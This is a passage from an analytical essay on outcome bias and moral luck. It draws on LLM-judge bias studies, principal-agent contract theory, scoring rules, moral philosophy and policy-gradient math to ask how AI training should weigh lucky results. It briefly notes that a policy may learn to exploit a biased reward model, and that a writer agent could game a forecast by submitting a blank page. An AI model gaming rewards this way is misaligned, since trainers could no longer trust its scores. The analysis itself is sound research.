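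Models in that study often exaggerated human patterns, partly because their answers varied so little. In another experiment, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its side effect on the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of people said he had caused it intentionally, but only 23% said so when it was beneficial. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always said he had caused the harm intentionally, and never said so about the benefit.

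Newer models do much better on a different hindsight test. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 everyday situations and asked how likely particular outcomes were. In separate sessions, Jhang told the models that one of the outcomes had happened, then asked them to ignore this and estimate its likelihood from the situation alone. A model with hindsight bias would give a higher estimate after learning the outcome.

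GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower numbers on average. They may be overcorrecting, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause, and the test items are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside. For Gemini at its high reasoning setting, the difference was only 0.9 points.

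The two studies don't show that the problem has gone away, because Almeida and colleagues asked about responsibility and Jhang asked about probability. A model can estimate the odds correctly after learning the result and still rate the person who took the gamble lower for a bad result, as Baron and Hershey's students did even when they were told the odds. A more direct test would give a current model all the facts of a decision, change only the result, and ask how good the decision was. None of these studies does this with the newer models.

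To credit luck fairly, a model must also recognise it consistently. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Talent or Luck?* that three older open models explained success and failure differently depending on a person's gender, race, religion or nationality.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

A flawed positive is a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning. Researchers call a model judge's failure to notice the faulty reasoning "fallacy oversight", and theorize that it happens because the judge looks only at the final answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured fallacy oversight in current models with 500 mathematics and science questions from CALM, an earlier benchmark.

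Each question comes with two correct answers, one with a clearer explanation. The benchmark's creators had GPT-4-Turbo replace the clearer explanation with nonsense but keep its final answer. A judge that preferred the clearer answer should now switch to the other one. Lukassen and colleagues measure overlooked flaws as the share of verdicts that stay the same minus the share that change when the judge sees the original pair again. For GPT-6.1 Sol this is 8% minus 1%, or 7 overlooked flaws per 100.

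| Judge | Overlooked flaws per 100, beyond chance |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |

The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models' rates ranged from 1 to 12.

Even these low figures are probably too high for some judges. The measure counts every unchanged verdict as an oversight, even when the judge chose the other answer from the start and was right to stick with it. GPT-6.1 Sol chose that answer in about 6% of the original maths and science comparisons, which could explain most of its score. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only about 14%, too few to explain its score of 35.

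However, the test is very easy. In one item, the explanation uses unicorn horns and the riddle of the Sphinx to work out the price of a pen. A judge that catches this might still miss a dropped minus sign or an unjustified step in a long proof, which are closer to the errors a trained policy would make.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, argue that fallacy oversight isn't a bias. They call a judge biased only if it responds to something irrelevant to quality, such as length or tone. In their view, a judge that misses a mistake lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to assess quality correctly. The distinction is useful, but the CALM test doesn't distinguish between the two failures. Both answers in each pair are correct, so the judge never has to choose between good reasoning and a good result. To test for outcome bias, researchers would have to keep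 the reasoning the same and vary whether the judge learns that the result was right.

### Would a biased judge train worse decisions?

Nobody in these studies trained an agent on the judges' scores. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit a biased reward model instead of improving its work. This is plausible, but they are warning about biases in general. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out because five of their nine main kinds of test need two answers side by side or refer to answers by label. The fallacy test isn't one of those five, so researchers could adapt it for reward models by scoring the sound and nonsensical explanations separately.

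A judge's scores can also shift without changing its verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges by adding a citation, changing an answer's tone, swapping the order or claiming that most people preferred one answer. On 19 to 24% of prompts, depending on the change, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 while its verdict stayed the same. A trainer who used the probability as a reward would pass these shifts on to the policy, and counting changed verdicts would not reveal them.

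Still, training on a biased judge's scores doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. Suppose a model grades the writer's drafts from the earlier example and adds a bonus $\beta$ whenever it is told that the team succeeded. Careful drafts succeed 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, so although the bonus makes individual scores less fair, it favours careful drafts by $0.3\beta$ on average.

A judge's bonus for good results favours the wrong choice when the worse choice succeeds more often. In Loewenfeld's example, the worse lottery pays more in two states out of three, so it would receive an average bonus of $2\beta/3$, against $\beta/3$ for the better one. If the judge otherwise scores the better choice higher by $q$, training favours the worse choice once $\beta$ exceeds $3q$. Whether real model judges pass that threshold depends on how much a known result raises their scores, which none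 of these studies measured. One could test this directly by training two copies of an agent with the same model judge, telling the judge the results for only one of them, and comparing the decisions they learn to make.

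## When is a result fair evidence about a decision?

A result is fair evidence about a decision when the judge can't see everything the decision-maker knew or did. In that case, a good result makes it more likely that the decision was good, so the judge should take it into account. The experiments on outcome bias deliberately removed this reason for using the result by giving the judge all the facts.

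### What the actor knew and what the judge can see

Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knows when deciding. Judge information is what only the judge knows when evaluating, which normally includes the result. Joint information is what both know. In the bypass case, the 8% death rate is joint information and the patient's death is judge information. There is no actor information for the judge to infer from the death.

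A result is usually some evidence about a decision, because it can reveal information that was available to the person deciding but not to the person judging. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier experiment in which nurses read about a colleague who made a mistake, such as leaving a bed railing down, after which the patient either fell out of bed or came to no harm. The nurses judged the colleague differently depending on the result, but this may have been reasonable. A fall suggests that the patient was restless or confused, which the colleague could have noticed but the nurses reading about the case could not.

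On this account, results deserve the most weight when the actor knew much more than the judge does, when the judge has little other evidence, or when the actor has a motive to lie about what he knew. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody made a bad decision.

People can also learn about the odds from a result, as when they see a card from the mystery deck. This helps with the next choice, but it doesn't make the first choice any better or worse, because nobody could have known the result at the time.

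### How much is a success worth?

In the example of the writer and the checker, the careful half of the drafts succeed 90% of the time and the careless half 60%. For a judge who sees only the final result, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.60$$

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.20$$

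From a starting point of 50%, a success raises the chance that the draft was careful to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. Failure is the stronger evidence because careless drafts fail four times as often as careful ones, while careful drafts succeed 1.5 times as often as careless ones.

The checker's repairs make success weak evidence. If careless drafts succeeded only 20% of the time, a success would raise the chance that the draft was careful to 82%. If careless drafts succeeded as often as careful ones, the result would provide no information about the writer.

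A judge who can read the draft and tell which kind it is should ignore the result. Most real judges can tell only imperfectly. Suppose a reviewer classifies drafts correctly 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to whether a draft of a given kind succeeds. If she calls a draft careful, there is an 80% chance that she is right. Learning that the draft succeeded should raise this to 86%, and learning that it failed should lower it to 50%. She should therefore take the result into account without letting it completely override her reading.

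In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) returned to the question of when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. According to Lipshitz's (1995) reply, also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. To establish this, a study that finds that results affect ratings must also rule out the possibility that raters were reasonably using the result to infer what the actor knew.

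Lipshitz objected that this criticism relies on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". For example, someone might argue that bad decisions tend to have bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was probably bad. The objection is partly right, because the conclusion depends on how common bad decisions are. If 95% of the writer's drafts were careful, a draft that failed would still have an 83% chance of being careful. But the failure lowers that chance by 12 points, so a judge is right to give it some weight.

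A result is also stronger evidence about a decision in some activities than in others. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) treats rewarding success as adequate where success and merit are highly correlated, as in chess, but not where luck dominates, as in roulette. But even in chess, a judge who can check every move with a strong engine learns little more about the quality of play from knowing who won.

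### Paying for results when effort is hidden

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) works out how much a worker's pay should depend on results when the employer can't see what he does. In the model, a principal hires an agent who dislikes both effort and risk. She sees only a payoff $x$, such as a harvest, which depends on his effort and on luck. A flat wage gives him no reason to work hard. Tying his pay to the harvest would give him one, but he would then bear the risk of bad weather, and she would have to pay him more on average to make up for it.

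Suppose the principal can also observe a second signal $y$. Under what is now called the informativeness principle, using $y$ improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what $x$ already provides. The signal is useless if the probability of seeing $x$ and $y$ together, given effort $e$, splits into two factors:

$$f(x, y \mid e) = g(x \mid e)\,h(y \mid x)$$

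The second factor doesn't contain $e$, so once the principal knows $x$, the odds of each value of $y$ are the same however hard the agent worked. If $x$ is the writer's draft and $y$ is the team's result, this describes the judge who can read the draft.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. Suppose a customer's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes once inside. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because only the break-in itself is evidence about the precautions. Similarly, the 1979 paper concludes that a repairman should earn more if a machine stopped because of a part outside his control than if it stopped because of a part he maintains.

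Even a very noisy signal has some value if it is informative and costs nothing to collect. When inspection is expensive, the principal can inspect only after bad results, as governments do when they hold inquiries into disasters. Under this policy, the writer's careless drafts would never be inspected if the checker repaired them. Random inspection, which Holmstrom also considers, could include those drafts.

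The lecture gives a formula for the best contract when the agent can choose between high effort $H$ and low effort $L$, and the principal wants high effort:

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the pay after result $x$, and $u'$ is how much the agent values a little more money at that pay. Since $u'$ falls as pay rises, the left side increases with pay. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive, and the fraction compares how likely the result is under low and high effort.

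If the writer were a person on such a contract, the bracket would be 1 − 0.6/0.9 = +0.33 after a success and 1 − 0.4/0.1 = −3 after a failure. Measured on the scale of the left side, a failure therefore changes pay nine times as much as a success does. A careful writer succeeds nine times as often as he fails, so the adjustments cancel out on average.

Under this formula, a better result can even lead to lower pay. Suppose a salesman sells 10 units in a bad year and 20 in a good year if he works hard, and 8 or 18 if he doesn't. Selling 18 units is a better result than selling 10, but it proves that he didn't work hard in a good year.

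Holmström points out that the principal in the model knows before the result arrives that the agent will have worked hard, because the contract makes hard work worth his while. She therefore has nothing to infer from a failure, yet she must still pay less after one. If the agent expected her to overlook failures, he would have no reason to work hard. Pay by results can thus be justified as an incentive that both sides accept in advance, even if nobody thinks an unlucky agent did anything wrong. Baron and Hershey similarly allow that harsher penalties for worse consequences may set clearer precedents, even when the judge knows what the actor knew.

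This defence doesn't apply to the principals who punished bad luck in the die game, because they could see exactly how much effort the agent had bought. As Brownback and Kuhn note, Holmström's analysis implies that paying for outcomes when effort is visible spreads risk badly and weakens the incentive to work.

The value of extra information in these models also depends on how much the agent dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about his average pay. The principal can let such an agent keep the whole payoff in return for a fixed fee, and the agent will then choose the right effort without monitoring. Standard reinforcement learning is closer to the risk-neutral case, since it trains a policy to increase average reward, and a trainer doesn't have to compensate a policy for risk.

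### Filtering out shared luck

Relative performance evaluation compares an agent with others who faced the same conditions. Suppose each agent's result is

$$x_i = e_i + c + \varepsilon_i$$

where $e_i$ is the agent's effort, $c$ is luck that everyone shares, such as the state of the market, and $\varepsilon_i$ is private luck. Subtracting the average result of $n$ peers removes $c$ completely. It also adds the peers' private luck, divided by $n$ in terms of variance. If private luck is independent and equally variable for everyone, the subtraction reduces noise whenever the variance of the shared luck exceeds the variance of private luck divided by $n$. With four peers, shared luck needs to be only a little more than a quarter as variable as private luck.

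Under an old accounting rule, an agent's pay should depend only on what he controls, which would exclude his peers' results. Holmström answers that the agent's own result already contains outside influences, and that his peers' results help to remove them. He also warns that comparing people who work together can discourage cooperation or encourage collusion.

Simple versions of this theory predict that companies won't pay chief executives for luck that the board can observe. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that pay rose as much with a "lucky dollar" as with any other dollar of performance. They measured luck using shocks outside the executive's control, such as changes in oil prices. They attributed the result to some executives having gained control over how their pay was set, and found that better-governed firms paid less for luck. *As Luck Would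 Have It*, a later analysis of energy companies, found that the pattern had persisted, with a 10% rise in oil prices increasing executive pay by 2%.

Gopalan, Milbourn and Song (2010), in *Strategic Flexibility and the Optimality of Pay for Sector Performance*, defend tying executives' pay to how their sector performs. An executive can't control her sector's performance, but she can try to forecast it and choose a strategy that determines how much the firm gains or loses from it. If her pay excluded the sector's performance, she would have little reason to make that choice well. Holmström likewise thinks it is generally unwise to filter oil prices fully out of oil executives' pay, because doing so would distort investment.

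This argument is convincing when executives chose their firm's exposure to the sector. An executive who inherits a set of oil wells and leaves them alone shows no foresight when the oil price rises. The argument also doesn't easily explain why better-governed firms pay less for luck, unless their executives have less freedom to choose a strategy. Both explanations are probably right about some firms. Firms may also raise pay in good times because rivals are offering more, without judging the executive's decisions.

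Football provides a cleaner test, because a coach can't choose how many injured players his opponents will have. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) studied dismissals in Europe's top five leagues over five seasons, using injuries to key opposing players as a measure of luck. Luck affected dismissals, especially when the team was performing below expectations, and bad luck accounted for most of the added effect in those cases. A board could have looked up the injuries and allowed for them. Some boards may have dismissed coaches to appease supporters, but that wouldn't make the result better evidence about the coach.

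### Scoring a forecast by what happens

A forecaster's real opinion is hidden in much the same way as a worker's effort. Suppose a third agent reads each of the writer's drafts and states a probability $p$ that the team will succeed. A proper scoring rule gives the forecaster its best average score when it reports the probability it actually believes. One such rule is the Brier score, a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ after a success and $p^2$ after a failure. If the true probability is $q$, the average penalty is

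$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$. For a careful draft, $q$ is 0.9:

| Stated probability | Penalty after success | Penalty after failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

When a task has a 90% chance of success, a forecaster that always claims certainty scores better than an honest one in nine runs out of ten. It still does worse on average because its penalty on the tenth run is so large. This result depends on how the penalty is calculated. If the penalty were simply the distance between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the honest forecaster's average penalty would be 0.18 and the falsely certain one's only 0.10, so the rule would train forecasters to exaggerate.

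The second term, $q(1-q)$, is the penalty from the uncertainty of the event. It is 0.09 for a careful draft and 0.24 for a careless one, so a forecaster that receives mostly careless drafts will score worse even if all its forecasts are perfect. Comparing forecasters on the same drafts removes this disadvantage. The writer also shouldn't be the forecaster, because it could get a perfect score by submitting a blank page and predicting failure.

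### A test for using results

Before using a result to judge a decision, the judge should ask whether she can learn anything from it about the decision that she couldn't observe. In AI training, the answer depends partly on the resources needed to inspect the agent's work. A language-model agent's drafts, messages and tool calls are usually on file, unlike a farm worker's effort, which is hidden. But reading thousands of drafts may take far more resources than running a verifier on the final product. The result is fair evidence about a draft for a trainer who hasn't read it. It is also informative for a grader who has read the draft but can't tell whether it is sound. It adds nothing for a grader who has read the draft and can tell.

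## Does anyone deserve credit for luck?

A judge might think that a result matters even when she can learn nothing from it about the decision. She could accept that a driver who kills someone drove no worse than one who got home safely, and still think he deserves more blame. If she is right, some of the punishment for bad luck is fair. Philosophers have argued about this problem, which they call moral luck, since the 1970s. They mostly discuss blame, but credit for good results raises the same questions.

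### The control principle

According to the control principle, we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains, this means two people shouldn't be assessed differently if the only other differences between them are beyond their control. We seem to rely on this principle all the time. For example, you stop blaming a woman for treading on your toes when you learn that somebody pushed her.

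We seem to judge people partly for things they can't control. *Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979) describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for his negligence. He is equally negligent either way, and he can't control whether a child runs into the road.

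Nagel was replying to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought such a driver should feel something different from a bystander's sorrow, perhaps including a wish to make amends, and he called this feeling agent-regret. Nagel agrees that the driver will feel terrible, but doesn't count the case as moral bad luck, because a faultless driver has nothing to blame himself for.

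Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person you are, and circumstantial luck is luck in the situations you face. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what you do. Resultant luck, which matters most here, is luck in how your actions turn out. Applying the control principle to all four would leave almost nothing to assess, since nobody chooses their temperament or the country they grow up in. Anyone who wants to exclude only resultant luck therefore has to explain why they stop there. Nagel himself thought the problem of moral luck had no solution.

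### Results as clues to intentions

Those who deny that resultant luck affects blameworthiness have to explain why it seems to. According to the epistemic reply, we rarely know how determined or careful someone was, so we use the result as a clue, much as employers use results to judge effort they can't see. A murderer has shown that he was serious, whereas someone who tried to kill and failed may have been half-hearted. If we knew that both had the same intentions and commitment, we would treat them the same.

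Many of our reactions to successful crimes may come from treating success as evidence of a wholehearted attempt, but this is a poor justification for punishing failed attempts less. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, David Lewis (1989) grants that success is some evidence of wholeheartedness, but calls it very unreliable. He argues that even if older criminals tended to be more wholehearted than younger ones, and age were a better clue than success, it would still be unjust to set sentences by age.

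Nagel also resists the idea that our verdicts are only passing reactions to good or bad news. In his example, a parent has carelessly left a baby in a running bath. As she runs upstairs, she already knows that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if it hasn't. The example shows that people can calmly believe that blame depends on the outcome before they know what the outcome is, though they could still be mistaken.

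### Responsible for more, or more responsible?

Michael Zimmerman (2002) has a good answer to the bath case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separates the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy the person is). Of two equally determined gunmen, only the one who hits his target is responsible for a death, but both are equally blameworthy. Similarly, if the baby had drowned, the parent would have been responsible for a death but no more blameworthy for leaving it alone.

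Zimmerman then applies the same reasoning to circumstances. In one example, George kills Henry after being insulted. Georg would have killed Henrik in the same way, but he is deaf and never heard the insults. Zimmerman considers Georg just as blameworthy as George, even though Georg is not responsible for having done anything. This is hard to accept, and Nathan Hanna offers a counterexample. Jenny grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits needed to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived under a regime like the Nazis', but she seems less culpable than people who actually collaborated.

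One could accept Zimmerman's distinction for results but reject his conclusion about circumstances. Lewis suggests a reason to do so. If two people would both give in to temptation but only one is tempted, they end up different in what they are like and how they act. Hitting or missing a target makes no such difference to the person who fired. This is probably the best place to draw the line, although some borderline cases remain awkward.

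*The Case Against Moral Luck* (Enoch and Marmor, 2007) also rejects moral luck. Enoch later supported this position with the example of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge whether her choice was rational from the odds she faced, regardless of the shot's result. Enoch argues that moral judgement can exclude luck in the same way. He adds that we have a practical reason to care about such judgements, because how well someone acted in her circumstances is a better guide to her future conduct than how things turned out.

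The example shows that we can assess a choice without considering luck, but not that we always should. Bernard Williams thought that later success might justify an artist who leaves his family to paint, though it seems to do little for the family. His critics doubt that success justifies the artist in any sense.

### In defence of results

We resent people who cause harm more than people who only risk it, and we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. Michael Moore thinks the best explanation is that those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also argues that philosophers use "luck" too broadly. In ordinary speech, a freak gust that deflects a bullet is luck, but a gunman who hits what he aimed at isn't lucky just because he didn't control the wind.

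But Susan Wolf offers another explanation for these feelings. She describes a virtue of taking more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than justice demands, much as generous people give more than they owe. We may want the driver who killed a child to feel worse and do more for the family without thinking him more blameworthy than other negligent drivers. Critics reply that we do judge him more blameworthy, so Wolf's explanation is incomplete.

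Michael Otsuka defends a compromise in which a person is blameworthy only if he could have avoided blame entirely, but once he knowingly takes a bad risk, the harm that follows can increase his blame. A careful driver who kills a dog is therefore blameless, and a reckless driver who kills one is more blameworthy than a reckless driver who doesn't. This view fits many people's reactions, and Zimmerman's distinction fits them about as well, since only the first of the two reckless drivers is responsible for a dog's death.

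Robert Hartman (2017) argues that if luck in circumstances can affect how blameworthy someone is, luck in results can too. He imagines three would-be murderers with the same plan. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. If Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target because of luck, he argues, then by analogy Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

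The argument depends on its first step, which is doubtful. It isn't obvious that a would-be murderer is any less blameworthy because he sneezed. Most people would more readily accept that luck matters when comparing a Nazi collaborator with someone who happened to leave Germany in time. But those two people have formed different intentions and done different things, so their case is much less like comparing a hit with a miss.

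### Lewis's penal lottery

Courts commonly punish murder more severely than attempted murder. Lewis asks how this could be just. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and is put to death, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Unequal punishment doesn't seem to help deter attacks, because attackers don't make a separate choice about whether to succeed.

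Lewis proposes that the practice is a disguised lottery. He starts with an open lottery, in which the court subjects an attacker to the same risk he imposed on his victim. If the victim faced an 80% risk of death, the attacker draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one.

Lewis then changes the procedure one step at a time. An official draws the straws before the trial, at first secretly and later in public. Winners serve a short prison sentence instead of going free. Next, an exact re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the attacker loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, the court uses the original crime instead. If the real victim died, the attacker is executed, and otherwise he serves a short sentence. This is how courts already treat Dee and Dum, and Lewis argues that none of the steps makes a significant difference to justice.

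If an attacker imposed a risk $p$, and the two penalties have severities $D$ for death and $S$ for prison, his expected punishment is

$$pD + (1-p)S$$

Dee and Dum imposed the same risk, so they faced the same expected punishment when they fired. The punishment is noisy but fair, in the sense used earlier for rewards, and it doesn't imply that Dee is more guilty. Lewis notes that if the risk was known to be exactly 50%, the court could instead execute attackers whose victims survived.

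Lewis points out that we accept lotteries as equal treatment when we have to hand out a burden that can't be divided. But courts can easily divide prison time and could give Dee and Dum the same moderate sentence, so they don't have the usual excuse for drawing lots. Lewis doubts that the penal lottery is just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

### When the luck is another person's doing

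In several of Nagel's cases, the luck comes from other people. In one, a would-be murderer's victim happens to be wearing a bullet-proof vest. Neville Chamberlain's agreement with Hitler at Munich would have been a smaller moral disaster if Hitler had died soon afterwards, before overrunning Europe. The Decembrists, who led a revolt against the Russian tsar in 1825, bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their troops suffered, although others inflicted them.

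Nagel groups the victim's bulletproof vest with a bird that flies into the path of the bullet. Under the control principle he is right, because the gunman controls neither. Similarly, if a passer-by pulls a child out of the path of a speeding car, the driver deserves no credit for the rescue, because he was as reckless as he would have been if the passer-by had stayed at home.

But a passer-by, unlike a bird, can also be judged, and deserves praise for the rescue. Likewise, if a toymaker uses a supplier's paint without testing it and the paint poisons children, the supplier may also be at fault. That doesn't make the toymaker any less careless, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

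Other people are also predictable to some extent. If the toymaker knows that the supplier has had trouble with lead before, we can blame him for taking a known risk, however the paint turns out. The same is true of a driver who knows that the road is icy, so predictability doesn't distinguish people from nature. Relying on people does add one new kind of fault, since a swimmer who ignores a warning flag because a lifeguard is on duty may force the lifeguard to risk her life.

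Carolina Sartorio and Sarah Bernstein think other people's actions can affect how responsible someone is for a harm. Bernstein compares two killings, each by two assassins. In one, either shot alone would have killed the victim. In the other, the victim is hardier and dies only because both shots hit him. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, each assassin contributes more to the second death, because the victim would have lived if either had held fire. On theories that define causation as a physical process linking cause to effect, each may contribute more to the first death.

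Matthew Talbert (2024) draws the opposite lesson from such cases. Changing your mind about the correct theory of causation shouldn't change your view of how blameworthy the assassins are. Talbert concludes that how much a person contributed to an outcome doesn't affect blameworthiness, and therefore that the outcome doesn't either. This is convincing for blameworthiness, but we might still need a theory of causation for other purposes, such as deciding how much compensation each person owes.

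### What people say when they compare both cases

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people ordinarily think, which psychologists can test. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an action was wrong mainly by the agent's beliefs and desires. For blame and punishment, they also consider whether the agent caused harm. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class and either does or doesn't burn her partner's hand. When she meant no harm, people thought she deserved much more blame and punishment if she burned it, but their judgments of whether she had acted wrongly hardly differed.

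In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) tested a version of Nagel's bath case. Two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son beside the bath for five minutes while answering the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, and Beth returns to find hers still standing where she left him. Some participants read about only one mother, while others read about both and rated each. They repeated the study with a toymaker whose untested paint either does or doesn't contain lead.

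The table gives the effect of the bad outcome in Cohen's *d*, the measure used earlier for the bypass experiment, when people saw only one case. It also gives the percentage of people who rated both agents the same when they saw both:

| Judgement | Bath, one case (*d*) | Bath, rated the same | Toymaker, one case (*d*) | Toymaker, rated the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% | 0.36 | 89% |
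| Blame | 0.39 | 87% | 0.33 | 83% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% | 1.07 | 55% |

When people could compare the cases, most followed the control principle in judging wrongness and blame, but many still wanted to punish the unlucky agent more. Judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness, whereas Cushman had found them closer to judgments of punishment.

Kneer and Machery go too far when they conclude that the philosophical puzzle "simply" doesn't arise. Participants who saw both cases always read the unlucky one first, and may have repeated their answers to look consistent. Seeing both cases also doesn't always remove the effect, since Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions of each medical case and often still rated them differently. And a majority can be wrong about what people deserve. Still, Kneer and Machery's results weaken Moore's argument, because the reactions he wants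 to explain seem to fade for most people once they compare the cases.

People who see only one case may be judging the agent's carelessness by the result. In another of Kneer and Machery's experiments, people put the probability of an accident at 59% on average if the boy had drowned and 47% if he hadn't. If he had drowned, they were also more likely to say that Anna should have known the risk, but no more likely to say that she did know it. In *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning from outcomes to minds "backwards inference".

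Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, point out that Cushman never told people whether Jenny took precautions. Someone who hears that she burned her partner might sensibly conclude that she was careless. In two experiments about a man who confronts a suspected burglar, they found that perceived negligence strongly affected judgments of blame, wrongness and punishment. When the stories differed more sharply in whether the man was armed and whether anyone was hurt, the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

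In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) consider the inference a mistake, because the effect is much weaker when people can compare both outcomes. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, they tried several ways to reduce the effect. Asking people to estimate the risk before learning the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine a different outcome. Having an expert state the actual risk worked best. But in their story about a farmer who doesn't protect her workers' lodgings against flooding, judgements about risk and negligence explained only about a third of the effect on punishment.

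These findings support the epistemic reply as an account of blame, since people blame the unlucky agent more mostly because they think she was more careless. They support it much less well as an account of punishment.

### Deserved rewards and useful rewards

People may treat punishment differently because it has purposes besides giving wrongdoers what they deserve for their past actions. It can also serve as an incentive, whose value depends on what people do because of it. Suppose a village offers a prize to whoever finds a missing hiker. Forty volunteers search equally hard, and the winner happened to search the right valley. She deserves the money no more than the others do, but the prize may have persuaded more people to search. Conversely, a surgeon who makes a sound decision on her last day before retirement may deserve praise even though it turns out badly, but praising her in private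 is unlikely to improve anyone's decisions.

Henning Jensen (1984) makes a similar distinction about blame. He considers two negligent drivers equally culpable even if only one hits a child, but thinks there are practical reasons to blame the other driver less. Everyone takes some risks, and blaming people fully for every risk would demand more care than they could manage.

The +0.25 that the writer earned earlier for a careless draft is a problem of incentives because it makes careless drafts more likely. A trainer can see this without deciding whether a neural network can deserve anything.

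Rewards and penalties for results affect behaviour only to the extent that a person's choices change the odds of those results. Suppose careless driving raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 3%, and the fine for an accident is $10,000. Carelessness then costs a driver an extra $200 on average. If the police could always detect carelessness, a $200 fine for it would give the same incentive on average without punishing bad luck. If a passer-by always prevented the accident, the $10,000 fine would give drivers no incentive to be careful, though a careless driver would be just as much to blame.

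## Does luck average out in training, and can it be subtracted?

Luck averages out of the standard training update, so on average the policy moves in the same direction as it would without luck. Luck still harms training when a trainer has only a few runs to compare or learns only from the runs that went well. Researchers have found ways to subtract much of the luck from a score, so a trainer can learn the same thing from fewer runs.

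### Why lucky runs cancel out

In the writer and checker example, the baseline is 0.75. Most careless drafts earn +0.25, but the rest earn −0.75, so careless drafts average −0.15. Training therefore reinforces many individual careless drafts but makes carelessness less likely in the long run.

The same holds for any policy that learns by Williams's rule. Split the reward into $Q(s,a)$, the average reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and luck $\varepsilon$, which averages zero whichever action the agent takes. The average update is then proportional to

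$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The luck drops out because it averages zero for every action. The baseline $b$ drops out because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

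To see how much noise is left, suppose the writer's policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of writing carefully, and starts at even odds. The last factor in Williams's rule is then +0.5 for a careful draft and −0.5 for a careless one:

| Draft | Final result | Share of all runs | Reward minus baseline | Push toward care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Success | 45% | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Careful | Failure | 5% | −0.75 | −0.375 |
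| Careless | Success | 30% | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| Careless | Failure | 20% | −0.75 | +0.375 |

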